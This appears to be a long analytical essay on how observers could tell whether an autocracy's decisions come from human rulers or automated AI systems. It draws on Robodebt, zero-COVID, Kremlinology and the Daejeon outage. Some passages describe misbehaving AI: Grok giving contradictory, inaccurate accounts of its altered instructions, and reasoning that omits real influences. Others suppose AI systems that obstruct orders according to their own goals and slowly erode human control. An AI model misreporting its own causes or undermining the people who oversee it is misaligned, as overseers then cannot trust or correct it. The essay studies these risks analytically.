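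Grok does not govern anyone, and people at xAI made the edits, so the case shows only that a system's positions can closely follow its configuration. Outsiders could see this link because xAI had published the instructions. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) documents several edits from a single week of July 2025 and notes that users normally cannot see such changes. Operators in a closed government could make them in secret.

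### What ministers knew about Robodebt

Ministers can fail to explain an automated scheme even when it is simple and people designed every part of it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. It took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost the job would average A$1,000. If that person had correctly declared no income while on benefits, the system would count A$1,000 of undeclared earnings for each of those fortnights.

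Recipients could send in evidence to correct this, but if they didn't, the department could demand money they had never owed. The scheme unlawfully raised A$1.76 billion in alleged debts against about 526,000 people, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

Emails in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) show how officials tried to explain the system after the press began to criticise it. On the morning of January 7, 2017, Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, received an email saying that the tax office supplied data for every fortnight. That evening he assured Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull that the department did not simply spread annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, although the system did so when a recipient failed to respond. The next day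 he asked how the system could detect a discrepancy if it often had no fortnightly data. Malisa Golightly, the senior official handling the response, wrote an account of the process for her colleagues that ended with "Is my understanding correct???" On January 9, a list of questions from a meeting with Tudge still included whether the tax office had fortnightly figures.

The explanations that did reach ministers had passed through several people who couldn't check them. Karen Harfield, who had taken over the programme, knew almost nothing about income averaging. Specialists drafted an email for her to send to Golightly, saying that averaging was a long-standing practice. The department then kept using that explanation to reassure ministers. Barry Jackson, another official, noticed that the justification amounted to "always been done this way" and asked where the law allowed it.

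Some officials hid what they knew, which made the government look more baffled by its own software than it was. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a manager involved in designing the scheme, had intentionally misled officials at another department while they were preparing the proposal for a cabinet committee. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017.

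Robodebt shows that a minister can be confused about an automated scheme even when the machine hasn't changed the policy. Its central averaging rule was a division by 26, yet a minister still couldn't describe it reliably after days of briefings. The royal commission called the scheme "extremely rigid" because its coded rules stayed in place until people altered them, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The government had an obvious human reason to abandon averaging in November 2019, since the solicitor-general had advised in September that parts of the process were unlawful.

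### China drops zero-COVID

Personal rulers often reverse course without explaining themselves, and China's abandonment of zero-COVID is probably the best recent example. For nearly three years the government used lockdowns, mass testing and quarantine to try to stop every outbreak. Xi Jinping took credit for the policy, and in May 2022 he told the party to struggle against anyone who questioned it. On November 22 the government's pandemic task force was still vowing that the policy wouldn't change, but on December 7 Beijing lifted most of the restrictions.

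Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, notes that no official source gives the date of the decision. Neither Xi himself nor official media announced the policy's end, and the phrase "dynamic zero-Covid" disappeared. The government had prepared so little that fever medicine ran short and patients overwhelmed hospitals. An observer looking for signs of a figurehead could have pointed to the sudden reversal, the lack of a named author or an explanation, and the officials who clearly had not known it was coming.

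Pei builds a convincing case that people made the decision to abandon zero-COVID. The Omicron variant was spreading despite the controls, and public spending on healthcare rose by nearly 18% in 2022. Xi had already secured his third term at the party congress in October, so he had less to lose by changing course. Protests broke out in several cities on November 26 and 27. Pei infers from three clues that the party's top leaders held an unannounced emergency meeting on November 27. The security chief convened his own officials the next day to carry out the leadership's recent decisions. A district of Hangzhou later mentioned studying the "spirit" of an undated leadership meeting. And a *People's Daily* commentator whose pen name sounds like "voice of the Center" pledged on November 27 to maintain zero-COVID unswervingly, but didn't mention the policy in the next day's column.

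Other accounts disagree about who moved first. ChinaSource's *The Collapse of Zero-COVID* argues that local governments misread signals from Beijing as an order to reopen quickly, and that Beijing then had to accept it. According to The Spectator Australia, the state news agency Xinhua later traced the change to a leadership meeting on November 10, before the protests. The South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid* notes that Beijing has never openly admitted that the protests were a main reason. All of these explanations involve people with understandable motives, and none depends on an automated system.

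Professional forecasters also failed to predict China's reversal on zero-COVID. RANE's *What China's Zero-COVID U-Turn Means for Xi's Future* (2023) describes an earlier forecast that strict controls would last through at least the first half of 2023. Outsiders' failure to foresee a reversal is therefore weak evidence that a leader has become a figurehead.

Other policies changed at the same time. Pei describes Xi making economic growth the top priority again and softening the tone of his foreign policy. These changes fit together, because a government worried about its economy has reasons both to reopen and to be more polite to its trading partners. A cluster of reversals is better evidence that automated systems are in control if no such shared motive connects them.

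A change that seems automatic and unexplained to the public may have been made by a person who knows the reason for it, as China's pandemic health codes show. An app gave each citizen a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could confine people to their homes. In 2022, after depositors in Henan province lost access to their savings, local officials reportedly turned the depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest, as Anastasopoulos and Lian recount.

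If personal rulers leave half of their reversals unexplained and a figurehead's government leaves three-quarters unexplained (both figures are invented), an unexplained reversal is only one and a half times as likely under the figurehead. Xi's failure to explain his reversal is therefore less useful evidence than Pei's finding, within three months and from public sources, of the pressures on the leadership and a probable date for the decision. It would be much harder to explain a government that kept reversing itself if years of leaks, memoirs and local press releases never revealed a meeting where the decisions were made.

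### People who defend choices they did not make

A good explanation from a minister doesn't prove that he made the decision, because people can fluently explain choices they didn't make. One version of this is called choice blindness. In the original experiment, by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive face in each. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in three of the 15 cases he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*.

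*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes an experiment in which 70% of the swaps between chosen and rejected faces remained undetected even after the experiment ended. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers found no significant difference between the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices on measures such as certainty, specificity and emotion. If that holds for politicians, an observer couldn't tell from how a minister talks about a decision whether it was the minister's own.

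Newer work suggests that many participants do notice when their choice is swapped. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs on a screen and swapped the chosen picture in 8 of each person's 30 trials. The participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time but could identify 84% of them afterwards. Their pupils widened at swapped pictures whether or not they complained. Ten people never objected, yet on average they later identified 6.7 of their 8 swaps. Eight of the ten admitted giving reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen, and most of the ten had assumed that the swaps were part of the experiment.

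Grassi and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that people are blind to their own choices. The newer finding offers little more reassurance to anyone trying to interpret a government, because a person who knows that a decision isn't his may still defend it. Stuart Robert, a minister who defended Robodebt in public, later told the royal commission that he had had "a massive personal misgiving" but was still a cabinet minister, according to The New Daily's *Stuart Robert admits to making false statements to support robodebt scheme* (2023). An official in an autocracy has far stronger reasons to go along with a decision. Picking a photograph is also a trivial choice. A ruler would surely notice if his decree on the succession came back with a different heir, though he might not notice a changed tariff on cement.

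### When the machine supplies the reasons

A ruler could ask the system why it changed course, but its answer might not be accurate. On May 14, 2025, somebody at xAI altered Grok's instructions without authorisation, and for a few hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes it doing so even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. When asked about this, Grok denied that anyone had programmed it to promote such ideas, according to eWeek. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* reports another reply, in which Grok said it had been instructed to accept the claim as real. Someone with only Grok's answers couldn't have known which to believe.

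Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which can show what influenced the answer. According to Willison (2025), xAI found that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it reasoned that it had none and searched for what Musk or the company had said. But written reasoning can also leave out an important influence. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, the 2026 comparison of chatbots, found that Grok's answers about gun control varied with the views on abortion that the user had expressed earlier. An explanation that discussed only guns would sound complete but omit part of the cause.

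A model's actions can also change more than its stated views. In Geng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5's stated political positions shifted in 1.7% of cases after web research, while its choices in practical tasks shifted in 9.9%. A ruler who checked his system by asking for its views might therefore miss most of the change.

This sign appears only when the system is fairly clumsy, because a ruler who is given good reasons for a reversal can explain it. Suppose a new version of the model recommends lifting a ban on grain exports and attaches two pages about storage costs and foreign reserves. The ruler finds them persuasive, his ministers read the same pages, and they all give the same sensible account on television. Nobody is lying, and the reasons may even be sound. But the policy changed because the operators installed an update, and without it the ruler would still be defending the ban with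 equal conviction.

### Questioning officials separately

A better test would be to question officials about details that a shared memo doesn't contain. An investigator would choose one reversal and interview several officials from different ministries separately, before they could compare answers. The investigator would ask each official which alternative came closest to winning, who opposed the change, and what would make the government change back. People who sat through the same argument should broadly agree, with the small differences expected when people answer honestly from memory. Officials who had only read the memo would agree on what it covered but guess at the rest.

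The officials should also predict what the government will do next, since someone who understands why a policy changed should have some idea of what will follow. Suppose each official makes 20 yes-or-no forecasts about follow-up decisions, and well-informed outsiders get 60% of such forecasts right. An official who knew no more than these outsiders would get 17 or more right less than 2% of the time, provided the forecasts don't all depend on the same event. The investigator should seal the forecasts until the decisions are announced, because a decision is easy to explain after the fact.

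Officials could forecast policy reversals accurately just by asking the system what it plans to do, or by learning the patterns in its decisions. If their forecasts were good for months and then became no better than an outsider's just after the operators changed the model, the officials had probably been predicting the software rather than helping to make policy.

Failing the test proves less than passing it, because the people who understand a decision may be out of the investigator's reach. In November 2022 most Chinese officials would have failed on zero-COVID, either because a few people at the top made the decision or because Beijing and the provinces were each reacting to the other. Tudge and Golightly would have failed on Robodebt, while Withnell might have passed. The ruler's own forecasts would be the most valuable, since a ruler who decides alone should at least be able to predict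 his own decisions.

No autocracy will let outsiders run such a test properly. Even in Australia, the National Anti-Corruption Commission needed thousands of documents and more than 40 witnesses to establish in 2026 what a few officials had known in 2015 and 2017. As the nearest practical substitute, diplomats from several countries could put the same questions to different ministries in the same week, write down the predictions and compare their records later.

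## Shrinking human staffs around key systems

Governments that automate work usually want fewer people to do it. Outsiders can often see the staff cuts in budgets, job advertisements and union complaints long before they learn what the software does, but the cuts also leave investigators with fewer officials to question. The cuts matter to a ruler because his staff do more for him than their official work. A tax official may warn him that a new levy will cause riots. Someone who grew up in a province can notice that its reported harvest is impossible. An officer can refuse to fire on a crowd, and clerks who know the rules can pay pensions from paper lists if the computers fail. A study of how officials spend an ordinary week would show little of this, so a government looking for savings can easily lose it by accident.

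### Four groups to count

An observer should count four groups of people separately. Checkers compare the system's output with the facts before it takes effect. Controllers, some of whom are operators, can change the system's instructions, restore an older version or switch it off. Outside informants, such as district inspectors, diplomats and census takers, tell the ruler about the country without going through the system. Substitutes could do the system's work themselves. One person can belong to several groups. For example, a tax inspector who visits factories and can still work out a bill by hand is both an informant and a substitute.

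Each group of staff leaves different traces. Ministries advertise jobs for checkers, a contract with a software company may state who can change the system's settings, and inspectors have travel budgets and regional offices. Substitutes need training, so if a customs academy stops admitting students, the supply of substitutes will run out as its last graduates retire.

Total headcount does not show any of this. One ministry of 10,000 people might dismiss 4,000 messengers and filing clerks but keep everyone in the four groups. Another might dismiss only 200 people, including all its field inspectors and ten of the twelve engineers who can switch off its main system. The second cut is much smaller but does far more damage to the minister's control. A government can also lower the official headcount by moving staff onto a contractor's payroll, even though the same people still do the work. Even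 a count of the right group can mislead, since a hundred checkers with nine seconds per file may catch less than ten checkers with an hour per file.

### Job cuts that governments justify with AI

On October 26, 2026, the Dutch government announced that it would cut about 25,000 civil service jobs, roughly 15% of the total, to save €3.5 billion a year from 2035. The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026) calls this perhaps the most ambitious government plan yet to reduce a state's payroll with technology. Police and defence are exempt, but ministries, inspectorates and the agencies that carry out policy could lose up to 60% of their staff.

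The inspectorates deserve more attention than the total, because inspectors check work and provide information from outside. The Dutch government will also have fewer advisory bodies and evaluate its policies less often, according to InternetUA's *ШІ замінить чиновників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Dutch ministers will still hear about their mistakes from parliament, the courts and the press, but an autocrat who made the same cuts would have fewer other ways to find out.

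The Dutch plan is poor evidence that software has taken over anyone's work. InternetUA and Stan (2026), in *Dutch government jobs*, both report that the plan for using AI is not due until 2027, months after the government announced the cuts. The government may also have had more staff than it needed, since headcount rose 41% between 2018 and 2025, and a 15% cut from that level would still leave it about 20% above 2018. Marieke Blom, chief economist at the Dutch bank ING, told reporters that governments had followed earlier cuts with more hiring.

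*Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Canada plans to spend $1 billion on AI and other digital technology in government while cutting the public service by 10% by 2029. In *Government Cuts* (2026), New Zealand's Public Service Association (PSA) accuses its government of sacking 8,700 workers and "hoping AI fills the gap". The PSA is a union with jobs to defend, but it also complains that the government is gutting IT teams just after rushing through a law that allows automated welfare decisions. If that is right, New Zealand may be losing the people who control its software while letting the software make more decisions.

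Measured savings are smaller than some of these targets. In a ten-month French trial, an AI assistant cut the time officials spent on writing by about 12% and on summarising documents by 16%, according to The Straits Times. An official who spends half the day writing would therefore save about 6% of the day. AI agents that do whole tasks could save much more, but AI also creates work for governments. Researchers led from Berlin's Hertie School documented 84 cases in 11 countries of people using AI to send officials more complaints, claims and requests, which the researchers call "agentic flooding". Staff numbers could therefore stay the same for years while software took over a growing share of the decisions.

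All these examples come from democracies. Autocracies don't seem to publish comparable figures, so an observer would have to piece them together from job advertisements, procurement notices and emigrants' accounts.

### Rulers who get stronger as their staff shrink

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Some commanders refused orders, and lawmakers voted to end martial law within hours. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that the refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Forethought warns that as AI replaces officials, officers and soldiers, nobody will be left to refuse or deliberately delay such orders. A leader with an AI workforce loyal to him personally could stage a coup without persuading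 anyone to join it.

On this account, a shrinking staff makes the ruler more powerful. Forethought adds that the friction of a large bureaucracy has always limited what leaders could do. If an order passes through five officials who each carry it out as the ruler intended 90% of the time, it will reach the public intact only 59% of the time (0.9^5). Replacing the officials with a loyal automated system could raise that to nearly 100%. A system with different goals could carry out his orders just as reliably when they suited those goals and obstruct them when they didn't.

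An outsider can't inspect the system's loyalty but may be able to see which people the ruler kept.

| Group | Ruler whose power has grown | Ruler who may be a figurehead |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | A few remain and report to him | They leave, or report to the operators |
| Controllers | He appoints them and can replace them | He can't replace them, or doesn't know who they are |
| Outside informants | Several remain and compete for his attention | They leave, or get their facts from the system |
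| Substitutes | They leave the army and police but remain in vital services | They disappear everywhere |

The people who run the system are probably the best guide to whether the ruler still controls it. If he dismisses the head of its technical staff and a successor he chose is at work the next week, he still has some control, but if three successive heads keep their jobs despite his public anger, he may not. A leader who is gathering power tends to enlarge his own office while the ministries shrink, and he has most reason to remove people who could disobey him, such as officers and prosecutors. Cuts based on cost would instead fall first on whatever work software does most cheaply, including work in the ruler's own office.

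The loss of informants is a more ambiguous sign, because rulers often get rid of people who report unwelcome facts. In January 2025, Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse in federal agencies, but this was not a sign that he was losing power. There can also be an innocent reason for having fewer people check the systems. Forethought notes that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they automatically create records that other AI systems can search for suspicious behaviour. A dozen auditors with good tools might therefore learn more than a thousand did before.

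The same ruler could also move from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one. He might replace his disobedient generals with a system that obeys him perfectly, hold unusual power for several years, and let the people who understand the system leave because nothing has gone wrong. An observer who checked only once could easily misjudge where he would end up.

### Whether people forget how to work without AI

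Staff who keep their jobs may lose the ability to do the work unaided. The best-known evidence comes from doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 of these doctors at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

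In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

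The software may not be why the doctors found fewer adenomas. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, notes that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once AI was in use. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas anyway. He also questions whether people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may just have changed their habits. Allan Tucker of Brunel University adds that the study covered only one AI system. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the ones they missed may mostly have been less dangerous.

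A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% afterwards, not a significant change. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards, but after adjustment their final rate was about the same as their first. Some of them performed very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

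Both results may be right. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the lost skill returns some time after doctors stop using AI. They also describe a three-year Japanese study in which detection rates without AI held steady, though doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it.

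If the Polish doctors had mainly stopped paying such close attention, a ruler's officials might likewise recover soon after he switched the system off. But the officials would probably fare worse than the doctors. A doctor using AI still holds the instrument and watches the screen, whereas an official whose system reads the file, decides the case and writes the letter may do none of the work for years. None of these studies tested people who had stopped doing the work entirely for that long.

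Offices lose skills more surely through retirement than through forgetting. If an office has 100 people who can do its work by hand, loses 8% of them each year and trains nobody new, about 66 will be left after five years and 43 after ten, even if none of them forgets how.

### The fire in Daejeon

An outage shows what a government can do without its automated systems, much as a ruler's long illness shows what it can do without him. An observer can list the decisions due while a system was down, then find out which ones officials made, who made them and whether the choices were unusual. If people had been deciding, policy should continue in the same direction, but more slowly. If the system had been deciding, choices might stop, or ministries might start to contradict each other again. The comparison is rough because an outage also creates urgent problems of its own.

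South Korea had an unusually large outage after a lithium-ion battery exploded on the evening of September 26, 2025, at the National Information Resources Service, a government data centre in Daejeon. The fire burned for nearly 22 hours. It destroyed 96 systems, including the internal platform that civil servants used, and another 551 were shut down, according to MLex's *South Korea scrambles to restore core government systems after data-center fire* (2025). Officials later revised the total number of affected systems from 647 to 709.

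The outage began just before Chuseok, one of the country's main holidays. Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* reports that the outage disrupted postal deliveries, mobile identity cards, cremation bookings, public procurement and the online service Government24. Civil servants lost their email and used private messaging apps until it came back. They also lost G-Drive, the cloud storage for their work files, which had no backup.

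Some offices improvised well. The fire cut off the national system for reporting infectious diseases, so the disease control agency told doctors to report the most dangerous ones through its existing hotline. Within 24 hours it had set up online forms for less urgent diseases. Hospitals and clinics phoned or faxed their cases to local health centres, whose staff typed them in. After the system came back on October 28, officials entered the missing records. For the diseases they compared, the makeshift forms had captured 3,913 cases, against 4,098 in the restored system, or about 95%.

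The government first estimated that the destroyed systems would take at least two weeks to rebuild, but recovery took much longer. By October 15, 309 of the 709 systems were working, including 77.5% of the top-priority ones, according to Asia Business Daily's *309 National Information Resources Service Systems Restored After Fire*. The last three returned on December 29, and the government announced full restoration the next day, 95 days after the fire.

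South Korea's government depended on these systems, but they did not rule it. Two days after the fire, the president was ordering ministries to concentrate on restoring services, as The Korea Times (2025) reported, so he could still set priorities without the data centre. A city depends on its waterworks in the same way, without being governed by them. An outage is evidence about a ruler's authority only if it affects the choice of policy, and an observer can't judge that from a long queue at the post office.

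The fire was also an easier test than losing a system that makes decisions would be. The equipment in Daejeon mostly stored records and passed them on, and the health workers who normally used it still knew which diseases to report and to whom. If software had been deciding which outbreaks justified closing a school, the agency would also have needed people able to make that judgment. The agency's substitute forms ran on commercial cloud services outside the data centre. A government whose backup depended on the same supplier or AI model as its main system could lose both at once.

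Outages may become less useful as a test. The National Assembly has approved 343.4 billion won for better disaster recovery and the gradual relocation of the Daejeon centre, so a future fire should cause less disruption. An automated system that ran from several sites might never stop long enough for observers to see who was making decisions.

### Whether a ruler can take decisions back

A ruler who delegates decisions can still be in charge as long as he could take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists options for replacing the system as part of what keeps delegation reversible. An autocrat always has the formal right to replace the system, but whether he could do so in practice depends heavily on who controls it and who or what could take its place.

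*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to take decisions back while elections and formal authority continue as normal. It describes a future in which AI is far more capable than most officials. Institutions come to see human judgment as slow and expensive, so they bypass it, and each time their people become less able to exercise it. Below a certain threshold, rebuilding that ability would take more resources than any institution is willing to commit. In Sahoo's simulations, governments reach the threshold in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 with safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, and no government has supplied data to check them against.

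Some threshold is plausible even without the model. If it takes three years to train a tax assessor and only experienced assessors can teach the course, a country that lets the last of them retire can't replace them just by spending more money. It would have to reinvent the job or hire foreigners. But a skill can survive outside the office that abandoned it. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an attack could disable GPS. The US Merchant Marine Academy had kept teaching it throughout.

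An observer can ask how long a ministry would need to resume the work by hand, and how much of it the staff could manage. If a system makes 2,000 decisions a day and the remaining officials could make 400, the ruler can take back a fifth of them at once. That may be enough if he takes back appointments and military orders and leaves parking permits to the system, but not if all 2,000 decisions are pension payments that people need this month.

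Regular drills are the best visible evidence that a ruler could still govern without a particular automated system. They are hard to hide, because turning off a ministry's main system for a day annoys a lot of people. A government that holds drills, changes suppliers now and then and keeps its training schools open probably hasn't lost that ability. The absence of drills is much weaker evidence, since governments neglect such preparations for ordinary reasons. South Korea, for example, was still building a backup for its disease reporting system when a battery exploded at a government data center.

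## Which classic Kremlinology signals would survive and which would mislead

Cold War analysts could not question Soviet ministers separately, so they worked from what the regime published and whom it showed in public. Each of their signals depended on a chain of causes from a powerful person to something an outsider could see. For example, when a party secretary gained influence, an editor would hear about it and change how the newspaper printed the secretary's title. If an automated system makes the decisions or writes the newspaper, the chain may no longer start with a powerful person, even though the newspaper looks the same.

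### How the analysts reasoned

Myron Rush studied Soviet media for the U.S. Foreign Broadcast Information Service and later wrote *The Rise of Khrushchev* (1958). He thought that Soviet leaders, who could not campaign openly for support, hid messages to their followers in published texts. In May 1955, for example, *Pravda* began to capitalize the first word of Nikita Khrushchev's party title, *Pervi sekretar* ("First secretary"). Rush admits in *A Neglected Source of Evidence* that the capital letter is tiny evidence for a large conclusion about Khrushchev's power, but he took it seriously because of what he found when he investigated a different oddity.

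On November 3, 1955, the Soviet press published a telegram in which a New Zealand official named Holyoake wrongly addressed Khrushchev as "general secretary", Stalin's old title. Soviet editors had chosen to print the mistake, and Rush guessed that Khrushchev was using it to bid for the title and its powers. If so, the title had probably been a sensitive subject since Stalin died in 1953. Rush checked and found that Stalin's obituaries had left it out, and that Soviet newspapers hadn't mentioned it between his death and the telegram. A few weeks after the telegram, the journal *Kommunist* mentioned that Stalin had held the post. The same search led Rush to the capital P in *Pervyi* ("First"). In 1956 the Central Committee elected Khrushchev "First secretary", with the capital, and in 1958 he became premier as well.

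Rush would explain one odd fact with a hypothesis, work out where else traces should appear if the hypothesis were true, and look there. He also insisted that nobody can interpret such symbols without a view of the political situation.

The historian Robert Conquest relied more on known facts about the leaders. In *Power and Policy in the USSR* (1961), he examined how Khrushchev came to denounce Stalin in the Secret Speech of 1956. He deduced that the party's top body, then called the Presidium, had settled its tactics at the last moment, and that one group might have threatened to take the matter to a larger meeting. Khrushchev later told a party congress that Molotov, Malenkov and others had resisted violently until he threatened to put the question to the delegates. Conquest sets the two passages side by side in a 1962 essay reprinted in *The Kremlin Then, Zhongnanhai Now* (2018). He defends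 Kremlinology there by arguing that the Soviet Union was "an organization of actual rulers" and that every political system has factions. A government run by software might still have factions, but those factions might not make the decisions.

The best measure of accuracy comes from the Second World War, when American analysts inferred Nazi intentions from German broadcasts. The political scientist Alexander George later compared their conclusions with captured documents, including the diaries of the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels. He found that 81% of the inferences were accurate, according to the CIA's *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988). George described the causal chain like this:

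Situation → leaders' estimates → expectations → policy → propaganda goals → techniques → broadcast

The analysts started from the broadcast and reasoned backward, using what they knew of how German propaganda had behaved before.

The 81% covers only inferences that "could be scored", according to the CIA's review *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*. If a third of the inferences could not be scored, and the analysts were right about half of those, their overall accuracy would be about 71%. They could also miss what they weren't looking for. Nobody had told the Americans to look for German worries about North Africa, so they kept looking for worries about a landing across the Channel or in northern Europe. More importantly, they already knew who ruled Germany, so George measured how well they understood a known leadership rather than whether they could find a hidden one.

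Kremlinologists were often wrong even about human rulers. The dust jacket of Conquest's *Russia After Khrushchev* describes the aftermath of the 1964 coup as a period of "instability and crisis", but Leonid Brezhnev, who took over, stayed in office until he died in 1982. Rush (1962) did better with *Khrushchev's Limited Dictatorship*, published two years before Khrushchev's colleagues removed him. Even in the Gorbachev years, *The Politburo*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, conceded that nobody could be certain how power was structured at the top. This record is a good reason to put little weight on any single signal.

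### Eight signals and their verdicts

The verdicts below assume that an automated system makes much of the policy while people still hold the offices.

| Signal | Historical example | What tied it to power | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank order and photographs | In March 1953 *Pravda* printed a doctored picture of Georgy Malenkov with Stalin and Mao | Leaders and their staff settled who appeared where | Shows standing among people, but misleads about policy |
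| Appointments and patronage | A shake-up of the party Secretariat in May 1960 signalled a campaign against Khrushchev | Patrons promoted people who would then owe them support | Survives for posts that control the system, but is doubtful elsewhere |
| Small changes of wording | *Pravda* capitalised Khrushchev's title in 1955 | Leaders used editors to signal to followers | Fails if software drafts or edits the text |
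| Unsigned editorials | On April 26, 1989, *People's Daily* condemned China's student protests as turmoil | Senior leaders dictated the line | Shows the official line, but not who chose it |
| Disputes between institutions | In June 1957 the Presidium tried to remove Khrushchev and the Central Committee kept him | The winners gained posts and influence | Shows who makes policy only if policy depends on who wins |
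| Budgets | In July 1961 Khrushchev raised published defence spending by about a third | Leaders had to choose between rival claims | Survives if redirected to computing and procurement |
| Access to the leader | From December 1922 Stalin supervised the isolation of the sick Lenin | Whoever controlled visitors and papers controlled what the leader knew | Survives if redirected to administrator rights |
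| Leaks | In 1964 a former KGB man warned Khrushchev's son of a plot | Plotters had to recruit people, and some of them talked | Becomes rarer and easier to fake, but stays valuable if outsiders can check it |

The table suggests that signals of rivalry among humans would still be accurate about those humans but would no longer show who makes policy, and that signals about resources and access would remain useful if observers applied them to the automated systems. Both claims are roughly right, but each needs a qualification.

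### Rivalry without policy

Ministers would still want promotions, bodyguards and a place near the leader even if software made every decision. They would probably still attack each other's policies. Conquest's essay argues that Soviet leaders, unlike democratic politicians, fought over power rather than policy and used policies as weapons. Khrushchev helped to defeat Malenkov by sponsoring "left" policies, then turned right. The group that tried to remove Khrushchev in 1957 included supposed liberals as well as hardliners. A faction's victory was therefore a poor guide to policy even when people made all the decisions.

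An observer can test whether rivalry still matters by checking whether policy moves toward the winner's position after a dispute. Suppose it did so after 16 of 20 disputes before a government adopted its automated system, but after only 10 of 20 since. The drop would suggest that rivalry had lost some of its influence on policy, though a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The observer also needs to allow enough time after each dispute, because a winner may adopt the loser's ideas as soon as the loser is gone, as Khrushchev did.

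Studying factions would still be useful when officials fight over the system itself. If the finance and interior ministries compete to write its instructions, the winner may influence thousands of later decisions, and traditional Kremlinology would show which ministry won. In June 1957, most of the Presidium wanted Khrushchev out, but he insisted that only the larger Central Committee could dismiss him, and it took his side. The dispute mattered because one institution could overrule another. An observer of a modern autocracy should ask whether any body can overrule the system, and whether ambitious officials are trying to join that body.

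Appointments would also become harder to interpret. *The Fall of Khrushchev and the Advent of Participatory Bureaucracy* (2007) treats the Secretariat shake-up of 1960 as the first obvious sign of the campaign against Khrushchev, whose opponents gathered around the party secretary Frol Kozlov. Analysts could draw such conclusions because a promotion usually had a patron behind it. But software trained on a government's old personnel files may keep favouring people who once worked for the ruler, because such people did well in the past. Their promotions would look like patronage even though no patron had chosen them.

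The fall of a patron would help to show whether patrons or software had been deciding promotions. When a patron is disgraced, his protégés usually stop rising, and some lose their jobs. Software trained on earlier files might go on promoting them for months, until its operators updated it. A ruler who decided to spare the protégés could produce the same result, so several such cases would be much more persuasive than one.

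### When software writes the newspaper and the seating plan

In Rush's account, the signal passed from a leader through an editor to a follower who knew how to read it. If software edits the newspaper, a change from *pervi* to *Pervi* may mean only that a new version has different rules for capital letters. An observer should notice if the software changes a hundred titles on the same morning, but it could also change just one because that official's title appeared differently in its source material. Observers can use estimates of how much text a language model wrote to recognize this danger, but not to learn who wanted a particular letter changed.

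Seating plans have the same weakness. A protocol program might arrange a platform by official rank, security risk and shared language. An agriculture minister could end up beside the ruler because both speak French. Photographs were never fully reliable either. *Pravda* made its picture of Malenkov with Stalin and Mao by removing the other people from a group photograph taken in 1950. The picture made Malenkov look like Stalin's heir, but he gave up his post as a party secretary within days.

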